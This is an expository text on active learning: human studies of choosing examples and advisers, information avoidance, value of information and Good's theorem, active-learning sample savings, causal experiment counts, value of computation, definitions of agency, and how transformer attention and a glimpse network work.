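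*Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) compared people who designed their own examples with people who saw random examples and with yoked partners, who saw the choosers' examples. Participants had to learn which of two television channels a drawing of an antenna would receive. For some, the channel depended on a single feature, either the antenna's size or its angle, and for others it depended on a combination of both. With the single-feature rule, choosers did better than people who saw random antennas by 0.47 standard deviations, which put the average chooser ahead of about 68% of the random group. With the combined rule, choosing gave no advantage. The yoked partners did not benefit from seeing the choosers' examples.

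Markant and Gureckis explain this by the learner's *hypothesis*, her current guess at the rule. If she thinks size matters, she will draw antennas of different sizes, near the point where she expects the channel to change. From each answer she learns whether to move that point up or down. Her yoked partner may be wondering about the angle, which her examples weren't chosen to test.

An earlier experiment by Markant and Gureckis supports this explanation. *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (2010) reports that participants who chose their own examples scored higher the closer those examples lay to the true category boundary. Their yoked partners, who saw the same examples without choosing them, showed no such benefit.

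MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the work with more people and again found that choosers did better than yoked partners. Their choosers also had an advantage with the combined rule, as did those in the 2010 experiment. This suggests that choosing still helps when people expect the wrong kind of rule, but helps less.

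### When a wrong guess leads to bad choices

The psychologist Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960) is the classic demonstration of how a wrong hypothesis spoils a search. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up in twos and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. Wason told them that each set fit the rule, because the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 participants found it without first announcing a wrong one.

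Trying examples that fit one's guess is often sensible. Someone who thinks a certain mushroom makes her ill would learn more by eating it again than by eating one of the thousand foods she thinks harmless. The strategy fails in Wason's task, where people guess that the numbers must go up in twos but the rule is only that they go up. Every set that fits the guess also fits the rule, so trying such sets can never show that the guess is wrong.

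Learners can also choose badly when the boundary between categories is fuzzy. Patterson and Karuza (2020), in *Schrödinger's category*, found that people in this situation mostly picked examples they could already classify, and understood the categories less well as a result. Deciding when to stop looking can mislead people too. Someone comparing two surgeons may stop reading reviews as soon as one looks clearly better, which happens soonest when the first few reviews are unusually extreme. Coenen and Gureckis, in *The distorting effects of deciding to stop sampling information*, found that people drew biased conclusions from samples they had gathered to make a choice.

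One remedy is to receive examples first. MacDonald and Frank had some people see random antennas before designing their own, and had others design first. Those who started with random antennas later designed more informative ones and improved more. They had probably used the random ones to work out what kinds of rule were possible.

This may also be why choosing often fails to help very young children, who have little to base a guess on. *No Evidence for Curiosity-Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning* compared infants who chose which objects to hear about with infants who heard about the objects another infant had chosen and infants who heard about random ones. It found no evidence that choosing helped them learn the words. In *Word learning from a tablet app*, toddlers learned words better when the app made the choices. Operating a tablet may have distracted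 them, so the experiment doesn't show that their choices were bad.

### Choosing whom to believe

In the egg experiment, Castro and colleagues had six of the 33 students watch an algorithm choose the eggs. These students did better than those who chose their own eggs when the hatchings were unreliable. But nearly all of them had noticed that the algorithm's choices soon closed in on the boundary, so they gave its latest egg as their answer. They had learned to rely on a good source without learning much about eggs, and people get much of their knowledge this way.

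Children are selective about sources from an early age. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers*, showed children two adults naming familiar objects, one correctly and one incorrectly. The adults then gave conflicting names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred the name from the adult who had been right. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* calls this the classic test of selective trust and reports that many later experiments found the same preference.

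Children can give more weight to a speaker's past accuracy than to the speaker's confidence. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers sided with a confident speaker over a hesitant one 59% of the time when they knew nothing else about either. The figure was only about 40% when the confident speaker had earlier been wrong about familiar animals. Children also want to learn something from the speaker. In *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, one character made statements that were true by definition, while another made informative claims that the children couldn't check. By the age of five, children consistently preferred the informative character, even though only the first was certain to be right.

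Some influences on whom people ask have less to do with knowledge. According to *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, preschoolers also consider whether an informant is attractive or belongs to their own group. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found a similar habit in adults. They showed participants other people's political views and how well those people sorted geometric shapes. Participants then chose whom to consult on a shape-sorting task that paid for correct answers. They tended to choose people who shared their politics, wrongly believing that these people were better at sorting shapes. Since participants had an incentive to choose the best adviser, shared politics must have distorted their judgement of who that was.

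### The regress in judging an adviser

People usually want an adviser because they lack some knowledge, but they need some of that knowledge to tell whether the adviser is any good. They could ask a second adviser about the first, but then they would have to judge the second. Suppose a learner judges advisers by how often they agree with her on yes-or-no questions. If she is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *r* and their mistakes are independent, the two will agree with probability *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), which depends on her accuracy as much as on the adviser's.

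When people judge advisers by how often they agree with them, those who most need advice are the worst at choosing who should give it. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 60%. A learner who is right 95% of the time will agree with the better adviser on 86% of questions and with the worse one on 59%, so she needs to discuss about 20 questions with each to have a 98% chance of ranking them correctly. A learner who is right 60% of the time will agree with them on 58% and 52% of questions, and needs about 550 questions with each for the same chance. Someone who is guessing will agree with every adviser half the time and can never tell them apart this way.

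Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that people judge advisers by whether they agree with them, and give agreement more weight when they are confident of their own answer. Judging advisers this way worked well when the advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants' own, even if nobody told the participants who had been right. When advisers and participants tended to make the same mistakes, agreement misled the participants. For example, a patient who has picked up a mistaken belief from a popular book will be impressed by a doctor who has picked it up from the same book.

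In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the title term for the mental mechanisms that protect people from misinformation. They distinguish checking the speaker's competence and honesty from checking the message against what the listener already believes. Both checks draw on existing beliefs, which may be false. In *When learning becomes impossible*, Asher and Hunter (2022) give a mathematical account of the worst case, in which a learner becomes unable to learn even though she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. This can happen under certain conditions because her beliefs affect how she interprets testimony, and her interpretation in turn affects her beliefs.

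In practice, people can often stop the regress at something they can check themselves. The four-year-olds already knew what the familiar objects were called. Anyone can look out of the window to check yesterday's weather forecast. The woman with the bad knee could not assess either doctor's knowledge of cartilage, but she knew which of them would profit from the operation. She could also ask several doctors, though their agreement would mean little if they had all relied on the same article. Each of these checks still leaves a gap. For example, a surgeon with an excellent record of performing operations may be a poor judge of who needs one.

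### Information that people would rather not have

Information can't make a decision worse for someone who reasons well and is free to ignore it. A person who cared only about knowing the truth or deciding well would therefore have no reason to refuse it when getting it takes no money or effort. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews many cases in which people do refuse it. For instance, investors check their portfolios less often when the market has fallen.

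Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the brain, is a more serious case. Someone with an affected parent usually has a 50% chance of having inherited it, and a genetic test can show whether they have it decades before any symptoms. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that few people at risk take the test. Untested people made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease, whereas people who knew they had it decided quite differently. The result would therefore have been useful to many of the untested. Refusing the test can still be reasonable, because there is no cure and someone who gets bad news may have to live with that knowledge for twenty years.

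People also avoid opinions they dislike. In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) offered people on both sides of the debate over same-sex marriage a better chance of winning money if they read the other side's arguments. Most people on each side declined. Some may have thought they already knew the arguments, but that alone wouldn't explain giving up a better chance of winning money to avoid a few minutes of reading.

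People moderately prefer information that agrees with their views, but this depends on what the information is for. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 91 studies and found an average preference of 0.36 standard deviations for agreeing information. People preferred information that disagreed with their views when it would help them reach a goal.

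### Which goals human inquiry serves

World goals guide much inquiry, as they did for the woman who wanted to walk without pain. Hart and colleagues found that they can even make people seek out facts they would rather not hear. But people also inquire when they have nothing outside themselves to gain. Nobody asked the 52 people who mastered all three monster families to learn them, they had no test to pass, and their pay did not depend on how they did. Ten and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people and other animals sought information about future events they could do nothing about.

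Curiosity presumably evolved because knowledge was useful, but a curious person need not have a hidden practical aim, just as someone who enjoys sugar need not be aiming to store energy.

It is harder to show that any of these people wanted knowledge purely for its own sake. The monster players may have wanted to relieve boredom or to feel clever, and people who avoid a genetic test don't want to feel dread. These goals concern how a person feels, so they are neither epistemic goals nor world goals. The pleasure of getting better at something keeps a person studying, while fear of the answer can stop the same person from asking. People therefore inquire to serve both epistemic goals and world goals, and their feelings help determine which questions they pursue.

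## How much a learner gains by choosing its data and computations

A patient who gets a second opinion spends time and money on it, and may then do what she would have done anyway. Decision theorists can estimate what the opinion is worth before she gets it. The same method works for an animal's glance, a program's request for data, or another minute of thought.

### What an observation is worth to a decision

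The *value of information* is the expected value of the best decision after making an observation, minus the expected value of the best decision now. Suppose the woman with the bad knee rates her possible results from 0 to 10. Exercises would get her to 5. The operation would get her to 10 if the torn cartilage is causing her pain, but only to 2 if arthritis is. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is the cartilage. The operation has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so she should choose the exercises.

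If a scan could tell her the cause for certain, she would have the operation in the 30% of cases where it helps and do exercises in the rest. Her expected result would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5. The scan is therefore worth 1.5 points, and she should have it if its expense and trouble amount to less than that for her.

A scan that is right 80% of the time is worth about half as much. It would point to the cartilage 38% of the time. She would then see a 63% chance that the cartilage is to blame and have the operation. Her expected result would be 5.78, so the scan is worth 0.78 points. A scan that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing to her because it wouldn't change her decision. Even if it pointed to the cartilage, she would raise her estimate only to 34%, and the operation beats exercises only above 37.5%.

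### Good's theorem and its conditions

None of these scans has a negative value before she subtracts its cost. The statistician I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who published a similar argument in 1931, and to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

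The proof compares choosing now with choosing after an observation. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability that the observation has result *k*, multiplied by the expected value of option *j* given that result. Someone who chooses now has to pick the same option whatever the result, so the most she can expect is maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*). Someone who looks first can pick the best option for each result, so she expects Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*). Looking first can't be worse, because she could still pick the same option whatever she saw. It is better if at least one possible result would change her choice.

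This guarantee holds only on average, so a true piece of information can still do harm. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to him whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected value of 7, so he would stay in. If he learns that it isn't raining, the expected value of going out rises to 10 and he goes, but if it is windy he gets 6 instead of 8. Finding out whether it was raining was still worthwhile given what he knew beforehand, because it raised his expected result from 8 to about 9.3.

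The theorem assumes that making the observation does not itself leave the learner worse off. A genetic test for Huntington's disease fails this condition for someone who would have to live with the dread. The observation also must not alter the things that the decision depends on. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The learner must also expect to revise her beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best option. Pettigrew adds that whatever she learns must be true, and that exactly one of the things she might learn must be true in any given case.

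Philosophers have found cases where seemingly free information is unwelcome. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who can find out who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the crime novel but would not enjoy it if she knew the ending. According to Wheeler, the usual reply is that learning has a hidden drawback in such cases. That reply fits the novel better than it fits another of Schwarz's cases, in which someone has filled two boxes with money according to a prediction of whether the chooser will look out of the window. Looking has no such drawback, but it is evidence about the prediction, and it leads the chooser to pick the box with the lower expected payoff. Ordinary learners rarely face such predictors, so the theorem is a good guide for most choices people and machines make about what to observe.

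Pettigrew also describes Graham Oddie's version of the theorem, which concerns only the accuracy of beliefs. It shows that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a learner's beliefs. A learner that aims only for accurate beliefs, with no practical decision to make, would therefore also have reason to accept free evidence.

### Finding a cut-off with ten tests or three thousand

A learner with no decision to make can instead compare observations by their *expected information gain*, which is how much each is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty, in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*, the uncertainty is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. To find the expected gain, the learner calculates the uncertainty that would remain after each possible result, averages these amounts weighted by the probability of each result, and subtracts the average from its present uncertainty.

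The woman's 30% estimate leaves her with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the cause of her pain. The perfect scan would remove all of it, the scan that is right 80% of the time would remove 0.24 bits on average, and the scan that is right 55% of the time would remove 0.006. So an observation can provide information and still have no value for the decision.

The number of bits also depends on what the learner wants to know. Asking how a coin landed yesterday would give the learner a full bit about the coin but none about the knee.

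*Active learning* is machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples get labelled or which experiments get run. The standard example of how much this can save is the search for a cut-off. Suppose a potter knows that a glaze cracks above some temperature, which is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and she wants to find that temperature to within 0.001. Each test tile gives her one label, "cracked" or "sound".

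If she fires tiles at random temperatures, she can take the lowest temperature at which a tile cracked as her estimate. This is close enough if at least one test fell in the range from the true cut-off to 0.001 above it. The chance that *n* random tests all miss that range is (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000, so she needs about that many tiles to be 95% confident.

If she chooses the temperatures, she can fire the first tile at 0.5. If it cracks, the cut-off is below 0.5 and she tries 0.25 next. If it is sound, she tries 0.75. Each tile halves the remaining range, so after ten tiles she is certain of the cut-off to within 1/1,024 of the scale.

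Part of this saving comes from planning alone. If she fixed all the temperatures in advance and spaced them evenly, 999 tiles would be enough, about a third as many as random testing needs. Using each result to choose the next temperature then cuts the number from 999 to 10.

Expected information gain explains the difference. A tile in the middle of the remaining range always gives one bit, and locating the cut-off to one part in a thousand takes about ten bits. A random tile is nearly as good at first. But once she has narrowed the range to a hundredth of the scale, 99 random tiles out of 100 fall outside it, where she already knows what will happen, so the average gain is less than 0.01 bits per tile.

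The gap also widens as the target gets stricter. To get within one millionth, she would need about 3 million random tiles or 20 chosen ones. In general, the number of random labels needed for an error of at most ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of chosen labels grows only with log(1/ε) (Dasgupta, *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*). *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses results of this kind to argue that a system that chooses its own data will outperform one that doesn't.

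### Problems where choosing saves much less

A small change to the potter's problem removes most of the saving. Suppose the glaze cracks only within a narrow band of temperatures and is sound both above and below it. She can no longer tell from a sound tile whether to fire the next one hotter or cooler, so she can't halve the range. If the band might be as narrow as 0.001, she may have to fire about 1,000 tiles before one cracks. Firing at random, she would need about 3,000 to be 95% sure of hitting the band, so choosing now cuts the number of firings by a factor of three instead of 300. Dasgupta showed in 2005 that the benefit of choosing depends on the problem in this way, and that for bands there may be hardly any benefit in the worst case.

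Nearly all the work is in finding the first cracked tile. Once she has one, she can find each edge of the band by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 more tiles. A colleague could therefore save her almost all the work by choosing a single example for her, a cracked tile with its temperature.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman argue that researchers have read too much into such worst cases. They show that choosing helps in the limit, often exponentially, in many problems where people had generally believed it did not. If the band covers a fifth of the scale, for example, she will probably hit it within the first few tiles, and then she needs very few more to make her answer more precise. The worst case still matters if she has seen only sound tiles. She may be right to guess that there is no band, but she can't be confident until she has checked the whole scale closely.

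Wrong labels also reduce the gain from choosing. If one label in ten is wrong, the chance that ten in a row are right is 35%, and a single mistake sends the halving search into the wrong part of the scale. If the potter fires seven tiles at each temperature and goes with the majority, the search takes 70 tiles and succeeds about 97% of the time. If four labels in ten are wrong, the same crude method takes about 1,600 tiles. Random testing would need more tiles too, many times its original 3,000.

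These figures assume that mistakes are equally common everywhere and that repeating a test gives a fresh chance of a right answer. Often neither is true. Tiles fired very close to the cut-off may crack about half the time, and those are the tiles a learner must test to find the cut-off. A labeller who misunderstands a case will give the same wrong answer however often the learner asks.

*A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) describes a method that works even when labels are unreliable. It never needs more labels than the usual bound for passive learning, and for some problems it needs exponentially fewer. A learner can therefore choose its examples without much risk of doing worse, but how much it gains depends on the problem.

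### What observation alone cannot settle

A passive learner will solve all these problems if it receives enough labels. Other questions remain open however much it observes, because two different explanations predict exactly the same observations.

Suppose a survey of knee patients finds that half of them exercise. Of those who exercise, 80% are free of pain, compared with 20% of those who don't. Perhaps exercise relieves the pain. Or perhaps people without pain find it easier to exercise. Here are the two models in numbers:

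| | Exercise affects pain | Pain affects exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% exercise | 50% are free of pain |
| Effect | 80% of exercisers and 20% of others are free of pain | 80% of those free of pain and 20% of others exercise |
| Exercise and no pain | 40% | 40% |
| Exercise and pain | 10% | 10% |
| No exercise and no pain | 10% | 10% |
| No exercise and pain | 40% | 40% |
| Free of pain if a coin toss makes them exercise | 80% | 50% |
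| Free of pain if a coin toss stops them exercising | 20% | 50% |

Both models give the same percentages for anything the survey could count. Surveying ten million more patients would measure those percentages more precisely but give zero bits of information about which model is right. A trial that assigns exercise by coin toss can distinguish the models, because pain then has no influence on who exercises. If the models start out equally likely, each participant provides about 0.07 bits, and a few dozen participants would usually be enough to tell which model is right.

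Observation can sometimes reveal the direction of cause when there are more variables. Rain and a sprinkler on a timer both wet a lawn, and neither depends on the other. But if the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler has probably been on. Causes that are unrelated overall become related among the cases where their shared effect occurs. If the wet lawn had caused both the rain and the sprinkling, they would have been related overall.

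Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments a researcher needs to find all the causal relations among *N* variables. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, *N* − 1 experiments are enough for more than two variables, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(*N*) + 1 experiments, rounded down to a whole number, are enough. For 1,000 variables, randomising several at once reduces the number of experiments from 999 to 10.

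The saving comes from testing many pairs of variables at once. To learn whether A affects B, a researcher has to randomise A and leave B alone. With eight variables, she can randomise 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first experiment, 1, 2, 5 and 6 in the second, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 in the third. For every pair, at least one of these experiments randomises one variable and leaves the other alone. But these experiments test some pairs in only one direction. If randomising A has no effect on B, B might still affect A, or the two might have no direct connection. She therefore adds a fourth and final experiment, in which she randomises nothing and observes which variables are directly connected.

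She could write out this whole schedule before seeing any results. In the potter's search, the gain came from adapting each experiment to the last one, but here, in the worst case, it comes from intervening. In easier cases, as Eberhardt and colleagues explain, a researcher can use earlier results to avoid unnecessary experiments.

Their figures are numbers of experiments, not participants. The researchers assume that each experiment has enough data to show every statistical relation without error, that no variable affects itself through a loop, and that there are no unmeasured common causes. They conjecture that 2 log₂(*N*) joint experiments, or about 20 for 1,000 variables, would be enough if there were unmeasured common causes.

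A learner needs data from the right interventions, but other people can carry them out. If a reader knows that a coin decided who exercised, a record of someone else's trial favours one model over the other by exactly as much as if the reader had tossed the coins. Without that detail, the results could look like another survey. Published records can also mislead if researchers report only the trials that worked, and a reader can't get data from a trial that nobody ran. A language model gets data from other people's interventions when its training text includes reports of experiments.

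### Choosing what to think about

Thinking takes time even when it needs no new data. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that a program could choose each step of computation in the same way it chooses an outward act. The *value of computation* is how much a further step of thinking is expected to improve a decision, minus the loss from the time it takes.

For instance, a chess player thinks a knight move wins 60% of the time and a bishop sacrifice 55%. If she had to move now, she would move the knight, but she could first spend a minute analysing the sacrifice. She expects a 25% chance of finding that it wins 85% of the time and a 75% chance of finding that it wins only 45%, which averages to her present 55%. She will play the sacrifice if the analysis goes well and move the knight if it doesn't, so her chance of winning becomes 0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 60%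 = 66.25%, an improvement of 6.25 percentage points. She should therefore do the analysis if losing a minute from her clock lowers her chances by 4 points, but not if it lowers them by 8.

Suppose instead that a minute spent on the knight move would change her estimate of it to either 58% or 62%. She would still prefer it to the sacrifice in both cases, so the minute would be wasted.

Skyrms shows that Good's theorem about observation also applies to someone who is only going to think. If thinking uses no time or other resources, it can't lower the expected value of her decision as long as she trusts her future judgement, meaning that if she supposes she will end up 70% confident of something, then on that supposition she is 70% confident of it now. Someone who knows that she talks herself into bad ideas late at night doesn't meet this condition, and she may do better not to think about the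 decision then.

Working out what a thought is worth is itself a computation, and it could take longer than the thought. Russell and Wefald therefore estimated the value of each step of thinking as if the program would act immediately after it. This is quick but can make a program stop thinking too early. If the chess player would play the sacrifice only after checking two replies, then checking either one alone has no value, and a program using this estimate might check neither.

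Some neural networks also learn how long to compute before answering. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains that a network trained only to avoid errors would compute for as long as possible on every problem, so its designers penalize it for each extra step. It then learns to stop once its answer is good enough. The size of the penalty depends on how much people are willing to pay for computing and how much they want a better answer.

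People also seem to weigh the value of their own thoughts, at least roughly. In a planning study published in 2022, Frederick Callaway and colleagues had people click on places along possible routes to reveal what each was worth, so that the researchers could see which steps people considered and when they stopped. People changed how they planned to suit the problem, broadly as a program would if it made the best trade-off between the benefit of more thinking and the effort it takes, though they departed from the program in systematic ways. In an earlier study of simple choices, such as between two snacks, Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths found that the best policy was to look at options that seemed both good and uncertain, and this policy predicted reasonably well where people looked. The agreement doesn't show that people calculate the value of each thought, since a learned habit could produce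 much the same behaviour.

### What more computing can replace

If computing took no time or energy, a program would not need to choose what to think about. In chess, it could follow every line of play to the end and then make the best move. Choosing computations therefore saves time and energy but doesn't give the program any answer it couldn't reach with enough computing. The saving can be very large. If a chess position offers 30 moves at each turn, there are about 656 billion ways to play the next eight moves, counting both sides. A program that checked a million a second would need more than a week. A standard method called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that can't affect the choice. If it considers the best moves first, it reaches the same decision after checking only about 1.6 million lines, which takes less than two seconds.

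Unlimited computing would not help a learner use the survey of knee patients to choose between the two models. By the rules of probability, the learner should multiply its initial odds on the models by the ratio of how well each predicted the data. Both predicted the data equally well, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The models are also equally simple, so simplicity gives no reason to favour either. Simulating the trial would not help, because the learner would first have to decide whether exercise affects pain in the simulation, which is what it wanted to find out. The results of a real trial would change the odds, whether the learner ran it or read about it.

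## When selecting information counts as agency

A chess program that drops hopeless lines and a thermostat that switches on a boiler both select among options, and people readily describe both as wanting something. If an agent is a system that selects its actions because of the outcomes it expects, then calling either one an agent requires knowing whether it expects anything. That is hard to determine from outside, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to do it.

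### Five accounts of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a way of predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises Dennett's view as being that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. A person playing chess against a program can't follow its calculations, but can safely predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win. Assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what gravity already predicts.

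Behaviour alone can make an accidental effect look intended. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock blocks the pipe as well as a plug would, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they act if their actions had different effects.

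The main example is a mouse in the middle one of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slides the opposite way 25% of the time. If it steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it steps left, its chance is 30%. If the experimenters then change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, a mouse that is after the cheese will start stepping left once it has learned about the change, so one that still steps right is acting only out of habit.

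The same method can distinguish a goal from a means. Suppose the experimenters give the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. A trained network generally stops adapting when training ends, so it isn't an agent by itself, but the network and its training process together are. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on whether one includes the process that produced it, and including that process makes almost anything designed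 with care an agent.

Two of the researchers behind the causal test, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, later helped to write *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which criticises it. The test needs someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, and the same mouse can count as an agent in a diagram with these labels but not in one without them. The test also answers only yes or no. MacDermott and colleagues propose a score instead, which measures how well a goal predicts a system's choices:

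1. Pick a choice that the system makes and a goal that it might have, stated as a utility for each outcome.
2. Model an imperfect pursuer of that goal, which takes each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). If β is zero, it chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it takes the best option.
3. Find the β that best predicts what the system actually does.
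4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the system's actual choices, and subtract log(1/*n*), the result of guessing at random among *n* options.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. Any system scores zero for a goal its choices can't affect.

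The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any program with fully predictable outputs gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing those outputs, so measuring a language model against its own text would reveal little. A system can also score low because the researcher didn't consider the outcome it pursues. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and they warn that a system may still have goals without such evidence.

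Neither the causal test nor the score depends much on how many things a system could do. Fornasiere and colleagues at the non-profit LawZero give this more weight because their concern is risk. They base agency on the same three components as Bengio and colleagues (affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence) and treat each as a matter of degree. A scale has very few affordances, since it can only display weights, whereas a chess robot can move pieces and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. They define goal-directedness as having preferences about the system's environment, and intelligence as how efficiently the system acquires and uses the abilities to learn, remember and reason.

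On this account, a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars, and removing any one of them greatly reduces the danger. A brilliant system with a strong goal can't affect the world if it has no affordances, and a system with many affordances but no goal has no reason to use them in any particular way. Fornasiere and colleagues give no formula for combining the pillars, so we can't use their account to rank a clever system with few affordances against a stupid one with many.

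Some philosophers of biology instead tie agency to self-maintenance. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues argued in 2009 that an agent must be an individual that keeps itself in existence through its own activity. A bacterium qualifies, because it swims towards food and uses the food to rebuild itself. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, similarly distinguish systems that produce and maintain themselves, which are arguably all alive at present, from AI systems that only appear to pursue goals. They note that broad formal definitions of agency can include thermostats and even soap bubbles. The biological account explains why outcomes matter to an organism, which can die if it chooses badly. It is less useful for predicting what a machine will do, because a program can beat a person at chess without maintaining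 itself.

### What attention does in a transformer

The word "attention" makes one common piece of software sound more like an agent than it is. The *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models, comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its attention layers let each word in a text draw on the others. For every word, the network uses numbers learned in training to calculate three lists: a *query*, which stands for the kind of information that would help with this word, a *key*, which stands for the kind of information the word offers, and a *value*, which is the information it passes on. The layer then calculates

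Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d* is the length of each key. *QK*ᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The softmax function turns these matches into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each match and dividing by the total.

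In the phrase "muddy river bank", the network has to work out which kind of bank is meant. In this example, *d* is 4, and the query for "bank" has a match of 2 with the key for "muddy", 6 with "river" and 4 with "bank" itself. Dividing by √4 gives 1, 3 and 2, and softmax turns these into weights of 9%, 67% and 24%. The new list of numbers for "bank" is then 9% of the value for "muddy", 67% of the value for "river" and 24% of its own. If one number in each value measured how much a word had to do with water, and it was 0.5 for "muddy", 1 for "river" and 0 for "bank", the new number for "bank" would be about 0.71. Later layers could then treat it as a bank of earth rather than a place to keep money. In real networks, single numbers seldom have such a clear meaning.

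Like psychological attention, attention in a language model gives some information more weight than the rest, depending on context. A function called softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so giving more to one word leaves less for the others, much as a person who listens closely to one voice misses another. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) describes how designers can remove this competition by replacing softmax with a function that lets several items have high weights at once.

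However, the layer still processes every word. It has to compare the query for "bank" with every key before it can assign any weights, and "muddy" still contributes its 9%. The exception is a fixed rule, common in language models, that gives no weight to words later in the text. Attention doesn't save any computation either. A text of 1,000 words needs about a million comparisons per layer, and one of 2,000 words needs about four million, whatever the weights are.

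A transformer's attention layers also don't use a first look to guide a second. *Machine Learning* (2025) points out that computing the weights involves no sequential processing. Later layers build on the results of earlier ones, but they reweigh the same words and can't fetch a new one. The woman with the bad knee chose her second article because of what the first had left out. Attention layers can't seek out missing information this way, so they don't perform active sampling.

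### A network that learned where to look

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014), published three years before the transformer, describes a network that samples actively. The network recognises handwritten digits by taking in one small patch of the image at a time. At each step, it combines the current patch with what it has kept from earlier ones and picks the next place to look. After a set number of these steps, called *glimpses*, it names the digit.

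They could train the naming part in the ordinary way, because they knew the right label for each training image. But nobody knew the right places to look, so they trained the part that chose them by reinforcement learning. The network chose each location partly at random and received a reward of 1 if it named the digit correctly and 0 if not. The training software then adjusted the network in proportion to (*R* − *b*) ∇ log π, where *R* is the reward, *b* is the expected reward, and ∇ log π is the direction of adjustment that makes the chosen location more probable. If the expected reward is 0.7, a right answer makes all the chosen locations more probable, with a strength of 0.3, and a wrong answer makes them less probable, with a strength of 0.7. A right answer reinforces useless glimpses along with useful ones, but over many images the useful ones gain more probability.

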